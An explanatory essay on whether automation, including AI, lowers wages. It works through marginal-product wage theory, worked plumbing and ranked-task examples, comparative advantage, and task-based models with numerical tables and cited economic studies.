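# Whether automation lowers wages when the work left to people is worth less than the work machines take over

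## How wages depend on the last task worth doing

Automation means that a machine takes over a task people used to do. A power loom automates weaving, and a program that answers customers' emails automates part of a clerk's job. Economists have long disputed whether automation lowers wages. David Ricardo, a founder of the discipline, told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the number of workers employers needed. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

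Optimists point out that machines raise output and that a richer economy can pay people more. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith describes the opposing worry that as machines take over tasks, people crowd into the ones that remain, and the excess labor there drives pay down. The obvious objection is that wages have risen through two centuries of automation.

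In a competitive market, the wage depends on the least valuable work that employers still hire people to do. If machines take over valuable work and people move to work worth less, wages can fall for all workers, not only for those whose tasks are automated, even while total output grows. Wages need not fall if the remaining work is worth as much as the work machines take over.

### A plumbing firm and its list of jobs

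Suppose a town has several identical plumbing firms and no other employers. Each firm has five equally skilled plumbers, and each plumber does one job a day. There are always more jobs than plumbers, so each firm takes the most urgent first. Fixing a burst main is worth $500 to the customer, a blocked sewer $400, a dead boiler $300, a leaking toilet $250 and a dripping tap $200. A new outdoor tap, worth $150, and a noisy pipe, worth $100, wait for another day. For simplicity, customers pay what a job is worth to them, and vans and parts cost nothing.

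The firm takes in $1,650 a day, which is $330 per plumber. It will not pay $330, because the fifth plumber brings in only $200, and at any higher wage the firm would do better with four. It cannot pay far below $200 either. A rival could send an extra plumber to fit its outdoor tap for $150, and would bid for anyone earning less than that. (With steps this coarse the wage could settle anywhere between $150 and $200. With many jobs and small steps the gap closes, so take the upper figure.)

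The $200 is the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker, measured here in money. The $330 is the average product of labor, total output divided by the number of workers. Textbooks state the hiring rule in the same terms. In a Macmillan textbook example, a firm facing a going wage of $100 hires workers until the revenue from one more equals the wage, which happens at the seventh worker.

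The plumber at the burst main also earns $200, even though their work is worth $500, because the firm can replace them. If they quit, the firm sends the plumber who was going to fix the dripping tap, and the tap goes on dripping. The firm loses only the $200 that fixing the tap was worth, so it would not pay more than that to keep the first plumber.

The American economist John Bates Clark worked this out in the 1890s. In *The Distribution of Wealth*, he wrote that when a mill's workers are interchangeable, an owner who loses someone from an indispensable job fills it with the worker from the least important one, so "it is the least needed work that will remain undone." Clark distinguished a worker's absolute productivity, the importance of the job they are doing, from their effective productivity, what the employer would lose if they left and the other workers were reassigned. Wages follow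 effective productivity. Clark considered this a general rule of commerce. The last bushel of wheat sold sets the price of the whole crop, and in the same way everyone of a given ability must accept what the marginal workers of that ability get.

The dripping tap is therefore the marginal task, the least valuable task that labor still does. The four jobs above it are infra-marginal tasks, which are worth more than the marginal one and yield a surplus over the wage. In the plumbing firm those surpluses total $650 a day. They go to the owner because the owner has a limited list of customers with urgent problems, and nobody can quickly find more such customers. Economists call an input that can't be increased quickly a fixed factor, and its earnings rent. Farmland is the classic case. Clark observed in *Distribution as Determined by a Law of Rent* that one person working a square mile of prairie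 gets a rich return and two get less per head. If plumbing firms competed for customers as well as for plumbers, they would bid down the price of an urgent repair, and much of the surplus would go to households instead.

Scarce expertise breaks the link between one worker's wage and another's marginal task. Suppose that only one plumber in each firm has a license to work on boilers. If that plumber leaves, the firm loses the $300 job because nobody else can do it, so the licensed plumber can hold out for up to $300 while the others get $200. The rule also depends on competition. Clark offered it as the standard toward which wages tend in a market without friction, and he knew that no real market was like that. Acemoglu and Johnson note that when employers and workers bargain over pay, the firm can keep most of the gain from a new technology if workers have little bargaining power.

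### Output per worker can rise while pay falls

Suppose a new machine can repair burst mains and clear sewers, but do nothing else. It rents for $50 a day, compared with a plumber's wage of $200, so each firm immediately rents two and the plumbers move to jobs further down the list. The $50 is the rental rate of capital, which is the cost of using a machine or a unit of computing power for a given time, usually stated per year. The rate has to cover wear as well as interest, so economists often quote it gross of depreciation, as *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) does.

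| Job | Worth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst main | $500 | plumber | machine |
| Blocked sewer | $400 | plumber | machine |
| Dead boiler | $300 | plumber | plumber |
| Leaking toilet | $250 | plumber | plumber |
| Dripping tap | $200 | plumber (marginal task) | plumber |
| Outdoor tap | $150 | nobody | plumber |
| Noisy pipe | $100 | nobody | plumber (marginal task) |

Each firm now takes in $1,900 a day, or $380 per plumber. After machine costs, that is $360 per plumber, up from $330. But the marginal task is now the noisy pipe, so the wage drops from $200 to $100. The plumber who always mended boilers takes the same cut, since the plumber assigned to the noisy pipe would do the boiler job for a little more than $100. The owner's surplus doubles, from $650 to $1,300. Nobody is out of work, and every customer who had a plumber before still gets the job done.

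The rise in productivity refers to the $360, but the wage depends on the $100. How much the wage falls depends on how steeply the value of the jobs drops down the list. If the two waiting jobs had been worth $200 each, the plumbers would have moved on to them and the wage would have stayed at $200.

Automation crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which pulls wages down. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also cuts costs and raises output, which pulls wages up by raising demand for the tasks people still do. This is called the productivity effect. The plumbers' town has no productivity effect because the value of each job is fixed. It would have one if cheap sewer repairs led people to build more bathrooms.

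Augmentation, unlike automation, makes people more productive at a task they keep, as a better drill does for a plumber. A faster plumber finishes more jobs each day, which pushes pay up, but also gets further down the list to jobs worth less, which pushes it down. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024), a review of task-based economic models, concludes that augmentation of this kind tends to have fairly small effects on wages, while automation can depress the real wages of the workers it displaces. It treats new tasks for people as a separate change that tends to raise pay for all skill groups.

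Even specialists can overlook the difference between average and marginal product. In 2014 the labor economist David Autor argued that machines had complemented construction workers, because a worker with an excavator and a nail gun can do a huge amount of work in a day. Brad DeLong objected in Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* (2015) that this described the workers' average product. By the definition DeLong had learned, machines complement labor only if more machines raise labor's marginal product. He was right about the definition, and it matters in cases like the plumbing firm, where machines raise output per plumber but are still substitutes for plumbers. Whether construction equipment did the same to builders is a separate, factual question, and we can't settle it from the amount of work they do in a day. The same distinction appears in *Automation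 and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI in an aging economy. In that model, more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises the real wage only if AI and labor are complements, which the baseline assumes.

Average and marginal product often move together, and Acemoglu and Johnson give two conditions under which they must. In an economy that fits the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard equation for output, the marginal product of labor is a fixed fraction of the average product. The two also move together if production has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output, and the cost of capital stays the same however much of it firms use. The plumbing firm doesn't meet the second condition because its customer list limits its work. Doubling its plumbers and machines would not double its revenue unless the number of burst mains also doubled. Much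 of the disagreement about automation and wages is over whether a similar limit applies to the whole economy.

### What the wage buys

The $100 is a money wage, but workers care about the real wage, which is the money wage divided by a price index. The difference matters especially here because automation makes things cheaper, which is why firms adopt it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* compares the median wage with the price of electricity and estimates that a smartphone is about 5,000 times cheaper than a person for a minute of multiplication. If competition among the plumbing firms cut the price of a sewer repair, plumbers who needed one at home would recover some of their loss. They would recover all of it only if the overall price of the things they buy fell by half.

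In the United States, average product recently rose while the real wage fell, as in the plumbers' town. Wages and salaries in private industry rose 3.1 percent in the year to September 2026 but fell 0.6 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). Over nearly the same period, output per hour in nonfarm business rose, as the agency reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. AI should not be blamed for this divergence. In an interview with Roytburg (2026) for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco attributed the weakness of real pay earlier in the year to oil-driven inflation. Pay commonly lags when prices jump, so one year of falling real wages is weak evidence about labor's marginal product. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judge in *Artificial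 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity is still small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

### Lower for some, lower on average, lower for everyone

Because the plumbers are interchangeable, they all earn the same wage, and they all lose when it falls. Real workforces are more varied, so "automation lowers wages" can mean quite different things.

The least controversial claim is that automation can lower wages for some groups, and Britain's handloom weavers are the standard example. It is not always obvious in advance who will lose. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) point out that computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, yet pay and employment in the two occupations moved in opposite directions. They explain the difference by whether the remaining tasks require scarcer expertise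 or less expertise.

"Lower wages" can mean a lower average wage, which is possible even when some workers gain. If nine workers each lose $10 and a tenth gains $50, the average falls by $4. *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) describes research that found the reverse, with wages rising on average in occupations with automated tasks even though some of the workers in them lose. The average therefore doesn't show how many people are better off.

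It can also mean that the real wage of every kind of worker falls. This is by far the strongest claim, because the losses have to spread. Suppose the town also had painters, and the machines came only to plumbing. Some plumbers would take up painting, which would limit the fall in plumbers' pay and lower painters' pay a little. For everyone's real wage to fall, displaced workers must be able to move into other people's tasks, the extra work they do there must be worth less than the work already being done, and the fall in prices must be too small to offset the fall in pay. A surgeon, for example, is better off if no plumber can take her job and she now pays less for plumbing.

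Labor's share of income can fall while wages rise, although people often treat the share as a stand-in for wages. Roytburg reports that the share in the United States fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker rises from $100 to $130 while the share falls from 60 to 50 percent, the wage rises from $60 to $65. In the plumbers' town, the share fell from 61 to 26 percent and the wage halved. DeLong offered a graph of the falling American labor share as a first sign that computers had become substitutes for labor, but the graph could not establish this because the share can fall whether wages rise or fall.

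Autor and Kausik (2026) go further in *Resolving the automation paradox*, arguing that a lower labor share would probably raise wages. They reason that when capital does more of the tasks, workers get a smaller share of a larger output, and up to some point the growth in output more than makes up for the smaller share. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labor share at which wages peak depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that all twelve rich countries they studied are still above that share. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent, and that the decline between 1954 and 2019 accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in real wages over those years.

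The proof is more reliable than the estimates, because the formula behind the estimates contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes with the unit of measurement. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the size of the effect and might reverse it. The result concerns the average wage, and Autor and Kausik accept that pay could fall in some sectors as the average rises. They also exclude cases where the labor share falls because firms have gained market power. In those cases, they would expect wages to fall, with no extra output to make up for it.

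## The argument in numbers, using a ranked list of problems

A longer list than the plumbers' makes it easier to change one assumption at a time. Imagine an economy of 100 interchangeable workers, each of whom solves one problem a year. The most valuable problem is worth 199, the next 198, and so on down, so that the nth problem is worth 200 minus n. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. People work on the top 100 problems. The hundredth is worth 100, which makes the wage $100,000 a year. Output comes to 15,000, and labor earns 10,000 of it. (Adding up the problems one at a time gives 14,950. The round figure treats the list as a smooth slope, as do the other totals here.)

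Now machines take over 50 of the problems people were solving, at no cost. The 50 people who did that work move down the list to the problems ranked 101 to 150. The 150th problem is worth 50, so the wage halves for all 100 workers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 100 | 150 |
| Output | 15,000 | 18,750 |
| Output per worker | 150 | 187.5 |
| Wage (worth of the marginal task) | 100 | 50 |
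| Labor's earnings | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else's earnings | 5,000 | 13,750 |

Output rises because each machine frees someone to solve one more problem. The first person to move adds about 100 and the last adds 50, so the fifty who move add an average of 75 each, or 3,750 in total. But each step down the list also takes 1 off the pay of each of the 100 workers. Each machine therefore lowers their total pay by 100, which is more than it adds to output.

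The owners gain 8,750, made up of the 3,750 of new output and the 5,000 that workers used to earn. Which owners gain depends on what is scarce. If anyone can copy the machines for free, machine owners earn nothing from them, and the whole 13,750 goes to whoever controls access to the problems, as the plumbing firm did with its list of customers. If instead there are only 50 machines, and each can solve any problem on the list, a machine is worth the same as an extra worker and rents for 50. Machine owners then collect 2,500 and problem owners 11,250.

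Autor (2026) introduces the marginal product of labor in the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* by asking whether anyone would miss us if we decided not to go to work. When one worker is absent in this economy, the loss to everyone else is 100 before the machines arrive and 50 afterward.

### Why the next problem matters more than the automated one

The wage is the same whichever 50 problems the machines take from people. If they take the top 50, which are worth 8,750 together, people end up on ranks 51 to 150. If they take ranks 51 to 100, worth 6,250, people keep the top 50 and add ranks 101 to 150. Either way, somebody is working on the 150th problem, and everyone earns 50. So we can't use the value of the automated work to predict how far pay will fall.

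As with the plumbers, how far the wage falls depends on how steeply the list slopes. Suppose the nth problem were worth 120 minus a fifth of n. The wage would again start at 100, but the same 50 machines would cut it only to 90. The wage halves in the main example because the slope, which is invented, is steep. Nobody has measured the slope of the real list, and much of the dispute over AI and wages is about that slope, though people use other terms for it.

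The wage falls only if machines also displace workers. If machines solved the problems ranked 111 to 160, which nobody was working on, output would rise by 3,250 and the wage would stay at 100.

People whose work no machine can do, like the plumber who went on mending boilers, lose as much as the others. The tenth problem is still worth 190, but the wage for solving it falls from 100 to about 50, because someone working on the 150th problem would take the job for 51. The problem's owner now keeps about 140 instead of 90.

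This assumes that the person at the bottom of the list can do the job near the top. Suppose instead that 50 of the workers are accountants and 50 are builders, and neither group can do the other's work. The problems on the list alternate between the two trades, so both groups start on a wage of 100. Machines then take over 25 of the accountants' problems. If people could change trades, the marginal task would be the 125th problem and everyone would earn 75. Because they can't, the accountants have to go further down their own half of the list, to a problem worth 50, while the builders still earn 100. The average wage is 75 in both cases, but the barrier between trades puts the whole loss on the accountants. It also reduces total output from about 17,190 to 16,875, because accountants are doing work worth little more than 50 while building problems worth nearly 100 go unsolved.

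Actual occupations are more complicated, because automation can change who is able to enter them. Autor and Thompson compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' work became easier to get into, and their wages fell by 13 percent while their employment rose by 175 percent. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) presents a model in which workers choose their occupation. In that model, wage gaps grow when employment responds less to a shock, which is consistent with the example of the accountants and builders.

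### Who makes this argument

The ranked list follows from standard wage theory, especially Clark's rule that workers of equal ability all earn what the least needed of them adds to output. Recent writers usually frame the argument in terms of crowding, or the displacement effect. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models automation that improves as firms gather data, describes crowding as a rise in the effective supply of labor for the remaining tasks. Some of the clearest statements of the argument, including Smith's and the one in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, come from people who reject its conclusion.

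Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) come closer to the language of marginal products. They study jobs that pay more than a worker's skills would earn elsewhere, and argue that automation targets these jobs because high wages make machines attractive. In an earlier draft, they wrote that automation moves people from jobs where their marginal revenue product (the revenue from one more worker) is high to jobs where it is low, which offsets some of the gain in productivity. In their account, the people who lose are those who have to leave a well-paid job, whereas in the ranked list everyone already earns the same, and those who stay lose as much as those who move.

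The crowding version of the argument leaves out the slope of the list, and without a slope crowding does no harm.

### A flat list, and new problems

Suppose there are 300 problems and each is worth 100. At first 100 workers solve 100 of them, produce 10,000 and earn all of it, because nobody can charge for access to a problem when 200 equally valuable ones are still unsolved. When machines take over 50 problems, the displaced workers move to 50 others that are just as valuable. The wage stays at 100, so workers still earn 10,000 in total, while output rises to 15,000. The extra 5,000 goes to the owners of the machines or, if competition makes the machines cheap, to the people whose problems they solve.

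A flat list protects wages less than this suggests, because the problems can run out. If there are 300 problems, 200 machines and 100 workers cover them all. One more machine would leave a worker with nothing to do. That worker would accept almost any wage, and if workers are interchangeable, everyone's pay would collapse. Steady wages through a long period of automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will hold up in the next stage.

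On the sloping list, new problems can reverse the fall in the wage. If 50 new problems worth more than 100 appear, and only people can solve them, nobody has to work on the lower part of the list, and the wage returns to 100. With 25 such problems, it would rise to 75. If the 50 new problems were worth 80 each, the wage would rise to 80, and if they were worth less than 50, nobody would work on them. New problems that machines can solve just as cheaply don't change the wage. The example also assumes that new problems appear without any labor, although finding or creating them may take some.

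People could also respond by working less. If 20 of the 100 workers retired when the machines came, the marginal task would be the 130th problem and the other 80 would each earn 70. Wages would fall less for those who stayed, but they would still earn less than before, and those who retired would lose their wages.

Automation might also make the remaining problems more valuable, as cheap bricks make bricklayers more useful. For the wage to return to 100 this way, the 150th problem would have to double in value, but output in the example has risen by only a quarter.

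This argument assumes that, across the whole economy, each problem on the list is worth less than the one before it. The economist Phil Trammell points out that this is a much stronger assumption than it looks. If cheap robots enter one line of work, the value of a person's work there normally falls, because expanding one industry alone makes its output cheaper and its inputs more expensive. The same holds for the whole economy only if it has decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input gives less than double the output. The ranked list has decreasing returns built in, since 50% more solvers produce only 25% more output.

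### When the machines' output becomes cheap

So far, the owners have charged customers the full value of each solution, so workers have gained nothing as buyers. Suppose instead that competition pushes the price of each solution down to the cost of providing it.

Before the machines arrive, each solution costs 100, the wage of the person who provides it. People pay 10,000 for solutions worth 15,000 to them, or 67 cents for each dollar's worth. Afterward, the machines' solutions are free and the 100 solutions that people still provide cost 50 each. People pay 5,000 for solutions worth 18,750, or 27 cents for each dollar's worth. Prices fall by 60 percent and the money wage falls by 50 percent. Half the money at four-tenths of the price buys 1.25 times as much, so the real wage rises by 25 percent. It rises by as much as output does because workers are now the only people with a claim on that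 output.

This is the strongest reply to the example within its own terms, and it works only to the extent that workers are the ones who enjoy the low prices. Call the value of all solutions, minus the wages paid for them, the surplus. It was 5,000 before the machines and is 13,750 after. If workers get a fixed fraction of it, they come out ahead only when that fraction is above about 57 percent. Below that, cheap goods make up for part of the pay cut and no more. (We can't count the price fall twice, either. If the figures on the list already measure what a wage will buy, then a halved wage is a halved real wage.)

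The argument in AI Frontiers also depends on how much better the machines are than people. Machines that are only slightly better take jobs without making anything much cheaper, so workers should hope for machines that are far better. The ranked list shows this if each machine costs 90 a year instead of nothing. Firms then bring in machines only until the wage has fallen to 90, which takes ten machines. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which credits earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, describes the same effect, in which displaced workers push wages down and lower wages make further automation less worthwhile. After paying for the ten machines, the economy is better off by only 50, while workers' pay has dropped by 1,000 in total. Workers would now need 95 percent of the surplus to break even. Economists call automation that saves so little on each task "so-so automation".

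If the machines keep getting cheaper, the wage falls with their cost until it reaches 50. By then the machines have taken over all 50 problems they can solve. Workers' total pay has fallen by 5,000, while output net of machine costs has risen by only 1,250. If the machines then become free, pay falls no further and net output rises by another 2,500.

How long an economy might spend in the early stage is uncertain. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell said it would be fairly short, since technology able to replace so many people would probably make output grow very fast. AI Frontiers also expects large savings because computing costs little compared with wages. Its argument extends even to an economy where machines can do everything. A shoemaker there would sell shoes for much less, but everything the shoemaker buys would be cheaper too, so an hour of work might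 still buy more than it does today. That depends on whether the price of shoes falls further than the price of everything else.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Smith's objection in Noahpinion relies on comparative advantage, an idea from international trade theory. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing that task than other producers would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even people who are worse than others at everything. Smith borrows a textbook example in which a venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

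AI faces a similar choice because computing power is limited. In Smith's example, one gigaflop of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth only $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith concludes that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible even if AI is better than people at everything. He says only "possible", because the argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it didn't save them, because they competed with motor vehicles for city land and human care.

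The ranked list shows that the objection leaves open how far wages can fall. Suppose the 50 machines are better than people at every problem. Because there are only 50 machines, all 100 people still have work, consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, and the wage is still 50. With 90 machines, comparative advantage still holds and everyone still has work, but the wage is 10.

Barnett (2025) makes this reply in general form in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food, and that people can always find work if they will accept any pay at all. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, accepts the theory and uses it to argue that tasks would remain for people even if machines were more productive at all of them. But he adds that the theory doesn't determine how much demand there would be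 for that work or what it would pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to an optimistic essay by David Oks, makes the same point about wages and extends it to the number of jobs. The critics are right on this narrow question, and Smith doesn't really claim otherwise. He bases his case for high pay on a separate argument, that AI would make society so rich that people would spend freely on whatever humans still do.

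In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where computers can do all valuable work and finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to replace a worker. In Smith's example, the AI is five times as good as the doctor, so a fifth of a gigaflop would replace her. While a gigaflop can earn $2,000 in engineering, replacing her would cost $400. Her appointment is worth only $200, so she can charge up to that amount. If compute becomes so plentiful that the last gigaflop in use earns only $50, replacing her would cost $10, and she couldn't charge more than that even though she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine.

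The answer therefore depends on whether compute loses value as it becomes abundant. Smith says it won't, because a richer society will demand more of it and pay more for its best uses. In the interview with Patel, Trammell gave what he called a pessimistic description of Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing. He said the value of computation halves every 18 months because we keep running out of good uses for it. Patel countered that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. That gives Smith some support, but it doesn't settle what the doctor will be paid. If better software can do her job with less and less compute, the cost of replacing her can fall even while the chip's rent rises.

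Restrepo's conclusion is more hopeful than the one drawn from the ranked list. According to Fortune (2026), he expects compute to go where it matters most for growth and leave the rest to humans, but he still finds that average wages are higher than before, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. That condition does not hold in the ranked list, where valuable problems are scarce too.

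## Models in which machines take over tasks one by one

The ranked list treats the value of each problem as fixed and has decreasing returns built in. Most economists who study automation use the task model, which has neither feature. In that model, production requires many different tasks, all of which get done both before and after automation, and doubling the workers and machines doubles output, but automation can still lower wages.

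### How the model divides up the work

Acemoglu and colleagues trace the model to the economist Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 described an economy with many product lines, each of which could use workers or machines. Growth came from inventions that let machines take over another line. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) sets out a compact version of the model.

These models divide production into tasks. Making and selling a smartphone, for example, takes design, chipmaking, assembly, quality control, accounting and marketing. The models rank all the tasks in the economy by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest. Machines can do the tasks up to some point in the ranking, and only people can do the rest. In the tasks machines can do, they are perfect substitutes for workers, so firms use whichever is cheaper. If a welder costs $30 an hour and makes 10 welds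 an hour, while a robot costs $20 an hour and makes 8, each weld costs $3.00 by hand and $2.50 by robot, so the firm uses the robot.

Automation moves the boundary between machines' tasks and people's tasks to the right. Someone invents a machine for a task that only people could do, and people and machines stay as good as they were at everything else.

Many older models treated automation as an increase in the productivity of capital. Under constant returns, such an increase can never lower the wage, so these models cannot be used to test whether automation does. A 1 percent increase in capital's productivity raises the wage by a percentage equal to capital's share of income divided by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. With a share of 35 percent and an elasticity of 0.7, both ordinary values, a 10 percent increase raises wages by 5 percent.

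### Displacement, productivity and the stock of machines

In the simplest version of the task model, buyers spend the same amount on every task whatever the prices. This is the Cobb-Douglas case. Suppose there is one unit of labor and K units of machines, and machines do a share b of the tasks. One unit of either makes one unit of any task it can do. Workers spread themselves evenly over the tasks left to them, so each of those gets 1/(1−b) units of labor, and each automated task gets K/b units of machine time. Output is then

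Y = (K/b)^b × (1/(1−b))^(1−b)

Workers earn whatever buyers spend on human tasks, so the wage is (1−b) × Y, where 1−b is the share of spending that goes to human tasks and Y is total spending. Automation lowers that share, which is called the displacement effect, and raises total spending, which is called the productivity effect.

If machines go from doing 40 percent of tasks to 50 percent, labor's share of income drops from 60 to 50 percent, so output has to rise by 20 percent to keep the wage where it was. Whether output rises that much depends on how many machines there are.

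| Machines (K) | Output before | Output after | Wage before | Wage after | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 1.00 | −15% |
| 4 | 3.41 | 4.00 | 2.05 | 2.00 | −2% |
| 9 | 4.72 | 6.00 | 2.83 | 3.00 | +6% |

When machines are scarce, automating another task takes machines away from the tasks they already do and raises their rent. With one unit of machines, each automated task has 2.5 units of machine time at first but only 2 once machines do half the tasks. A worker initially costs 1.5 times as much as a machine, but by that point the two cost the same, so automating the last of these tasks saves nothing. Output grows by 2 percent, and labor's share falls by a sixth. With nine units of machines, a worker costs 13.5 times as much as a machine at the start and still nine times as much at the end. Automating each task therefore saves a great deal, and output grows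 by 27 percent.

Automating another 1 percent of all tasks raises output by about ln(W/R) percent, where W is the wage and R is the rental rate of a machine. It also cuts labor's share by 1/(1−b) percent, where b is the share of tasks machines already do. The wage therefore rises only if ln(W/R) is greater than 1/(1−b). When machines do 40 percent of tasks, a worker must cost more than 5.3 times as much as a machine for the wage to rise. This threshold is 7.4 times at 50 percent and 148 times at 80 percent, because each task is then a larger part of the work people have left.

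A firm automates as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper, even if the savings are not on that scale, so there is a wide range in which automation is profitable for the firm but lowers the wage. So-so automation falls in this range. As Acemoglu and colleagues explain, machines and workers are such close substitutes within a task that even a small cost advantage moves a lot of work to machines, with little gain in output.

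Whether a machine is so-so depends on its price as well as on how good it is. The machines in the three rows of the table are identical, and each does exactly what a worker does. They are so-so in the top row because they are scarce and therefore expensive.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's general formula allows buyers to respond to prices. The percentage change in the wage is the growth in output minus the share of labor's tasks that machines take, all divided by the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In their numerical example, with an elasticity of 0.7, wages fall whenever the capital stock is between 2 and 6.5 times a year's output. The American figure is about 3. (The example implies that machines already do 40 percent of tasks, in which case the formula gives an upper limit of about 4.6, but 3 is inside either range.) The example shows that wages can fall under realistic numbers, but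 it doesn't estimate how likely that is. The figure of 3 also includes buildings, which can't take over workers' tasks.

Plentiful machines delay the fall in wages but do not rule it out. If automation continues in the economy with nine units of machines, the wage peaks at about 3.01 when machines do just over half the tasks. It is 2.57 when they do 70 percent and 1.00 when they do 90 percent, even though output has reached 10 by then. Autor and Kausik's proof is about the same peak.

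So constant returns to scale don't protect wages if the stock of machines is fixed. The fixed stock lets automation lower wages here, as the limited supply of valuable problems did in the ranked list. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) also finds that automation may reduce wages in a version of its model with fixed capital. In practice the stock can grow, because automation raises the rent on machines (from 0.78 to 1.00 in the first row), which gives investors a reason to build more.

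The task model also starts from a different premise, that the tasks left to people are initially just as valuable as the ones machines take. Their value falls because more people are doing them. Displaced plumbers, by contrast, earned less because the other jobs open to them were less urgent.

### Better machines for work machines already do

Papers on the task model often use "marginal task" for a task that two kinds of worker, or a worker and a machine, could do at about the same cost. "Boundary task" is a clearer name, because "marginal task" could also be taken to mean the least valuable task people still do, such as fixing a noisy pipe. A task at the boundary with machines, such as reading a medical scan, may be very valuable, and the least valuable human work may be far beyond what any machine can do.

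Progress away from the boundary has the opposite effect on wages. Suppose machines do half the tasks and become four times as good at them. This raises output as much as having four times as many machines would, so the wage goes from 1.00 to 2.00. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation. It displaces nobody, and it makes the goods that go with human work more plentiful.

Machines usually become more numerous and spread to new tasks at the same time, so the two effects on wages are hard to separate in historical data. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of machines doing 40 percent of tasks and ends with four units doing half. The wage rises by 70 percent, from 1.18 to 2.00. If the four units still did only 40 percent of tasks, the wage would have been 2.05. The whole gain therefore came from having more machines, and the spread to new tasks lowered the wage by 0.05,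 though an observer could mistakenly credit automation for the rise.

The effect on wages also depends on what limits automation. If firms could already automate more tasks but find it too expensive, inventing a machine for another task changes nothing. If machines then improve and firms automate more tasks as a result, those tasks cost about the same whether people or machines do them. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that shifting these tasks to machines has almost no effect on output, and the wage rises because the machines are better. In their model, which has one kind of worker, wages fall only when an invention lets firms automate tasks they would have automated earlier if they could.

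### When human tasks become the bottleneck

In the models so far, buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task. If tasks are instead complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, buyers can't easily replace one task with more of another. For example, a builder with plenty of free bricks still needs a roofer for every house.

Suppose machines do half the tasks, and the stock of machines grows from one unit to nine. In each case below, the economy starts with output of 2.00, a wage of 1.00 and a labor share of 50 percent.

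| Elasticity between tasks | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 3.60 | 3.24 | 90% |
| 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 8.00 | 2.00 | 25% |

When the tasks are complements, output grows least and wages grow most. Machine-made output is so plentiful that a little more of it adds little, while the supply of human work limits total output, so buyers bid up its price. This reverses the premise that the work left to people is worth less. An hour of human work more than triples in value, although the work itself doesn't change.

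But complementarity can also make automation more harmful. The next table shows how the wage changes in a repeat of the earlier experiment, in which machines go from doing 40 percent of tasks to doing 50 percent.

| Machines (K) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25% | −15% | −8% |
| 4 | +14% | −2% | −5% |
| 9 | +28% | +6% | −3% |

When machines are scarce, complementarity between tasks makes wages fall further. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, but buyers don't want much more of what those tasks produce, so its price drops sharply. When machines are plentiful, human work is the bottleneck, and automating part of it frees people to do more of the rest. Complementarity is therefore reassuring about wages only in an economy that already has plenty of machine output.

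Most modelers assume that tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this the realistic case. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.5, based on an estimate of how easily firms substitute between production workers, tech workers and others.

A bottleneck also attracts inventors, because the scarcer human work becomes, the more a firm saves by automating it. *Data-Driven Automation* models this process with data that keeps improving the machines. When tasks are sufficiently complementary, better machines keep raising the value of human work but also leave people with fewer and fewer tasks. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly and wages stagnate. When tasks are easier to substitute, automation can stop before it reaches all of them, and wages keep growing.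 The usual ranking, in which complementarity is better for wages, reverses here because machines can take over the bottleneck tasks that would otherwise protect wages.

### Jobs in which one weak task spoils the rest

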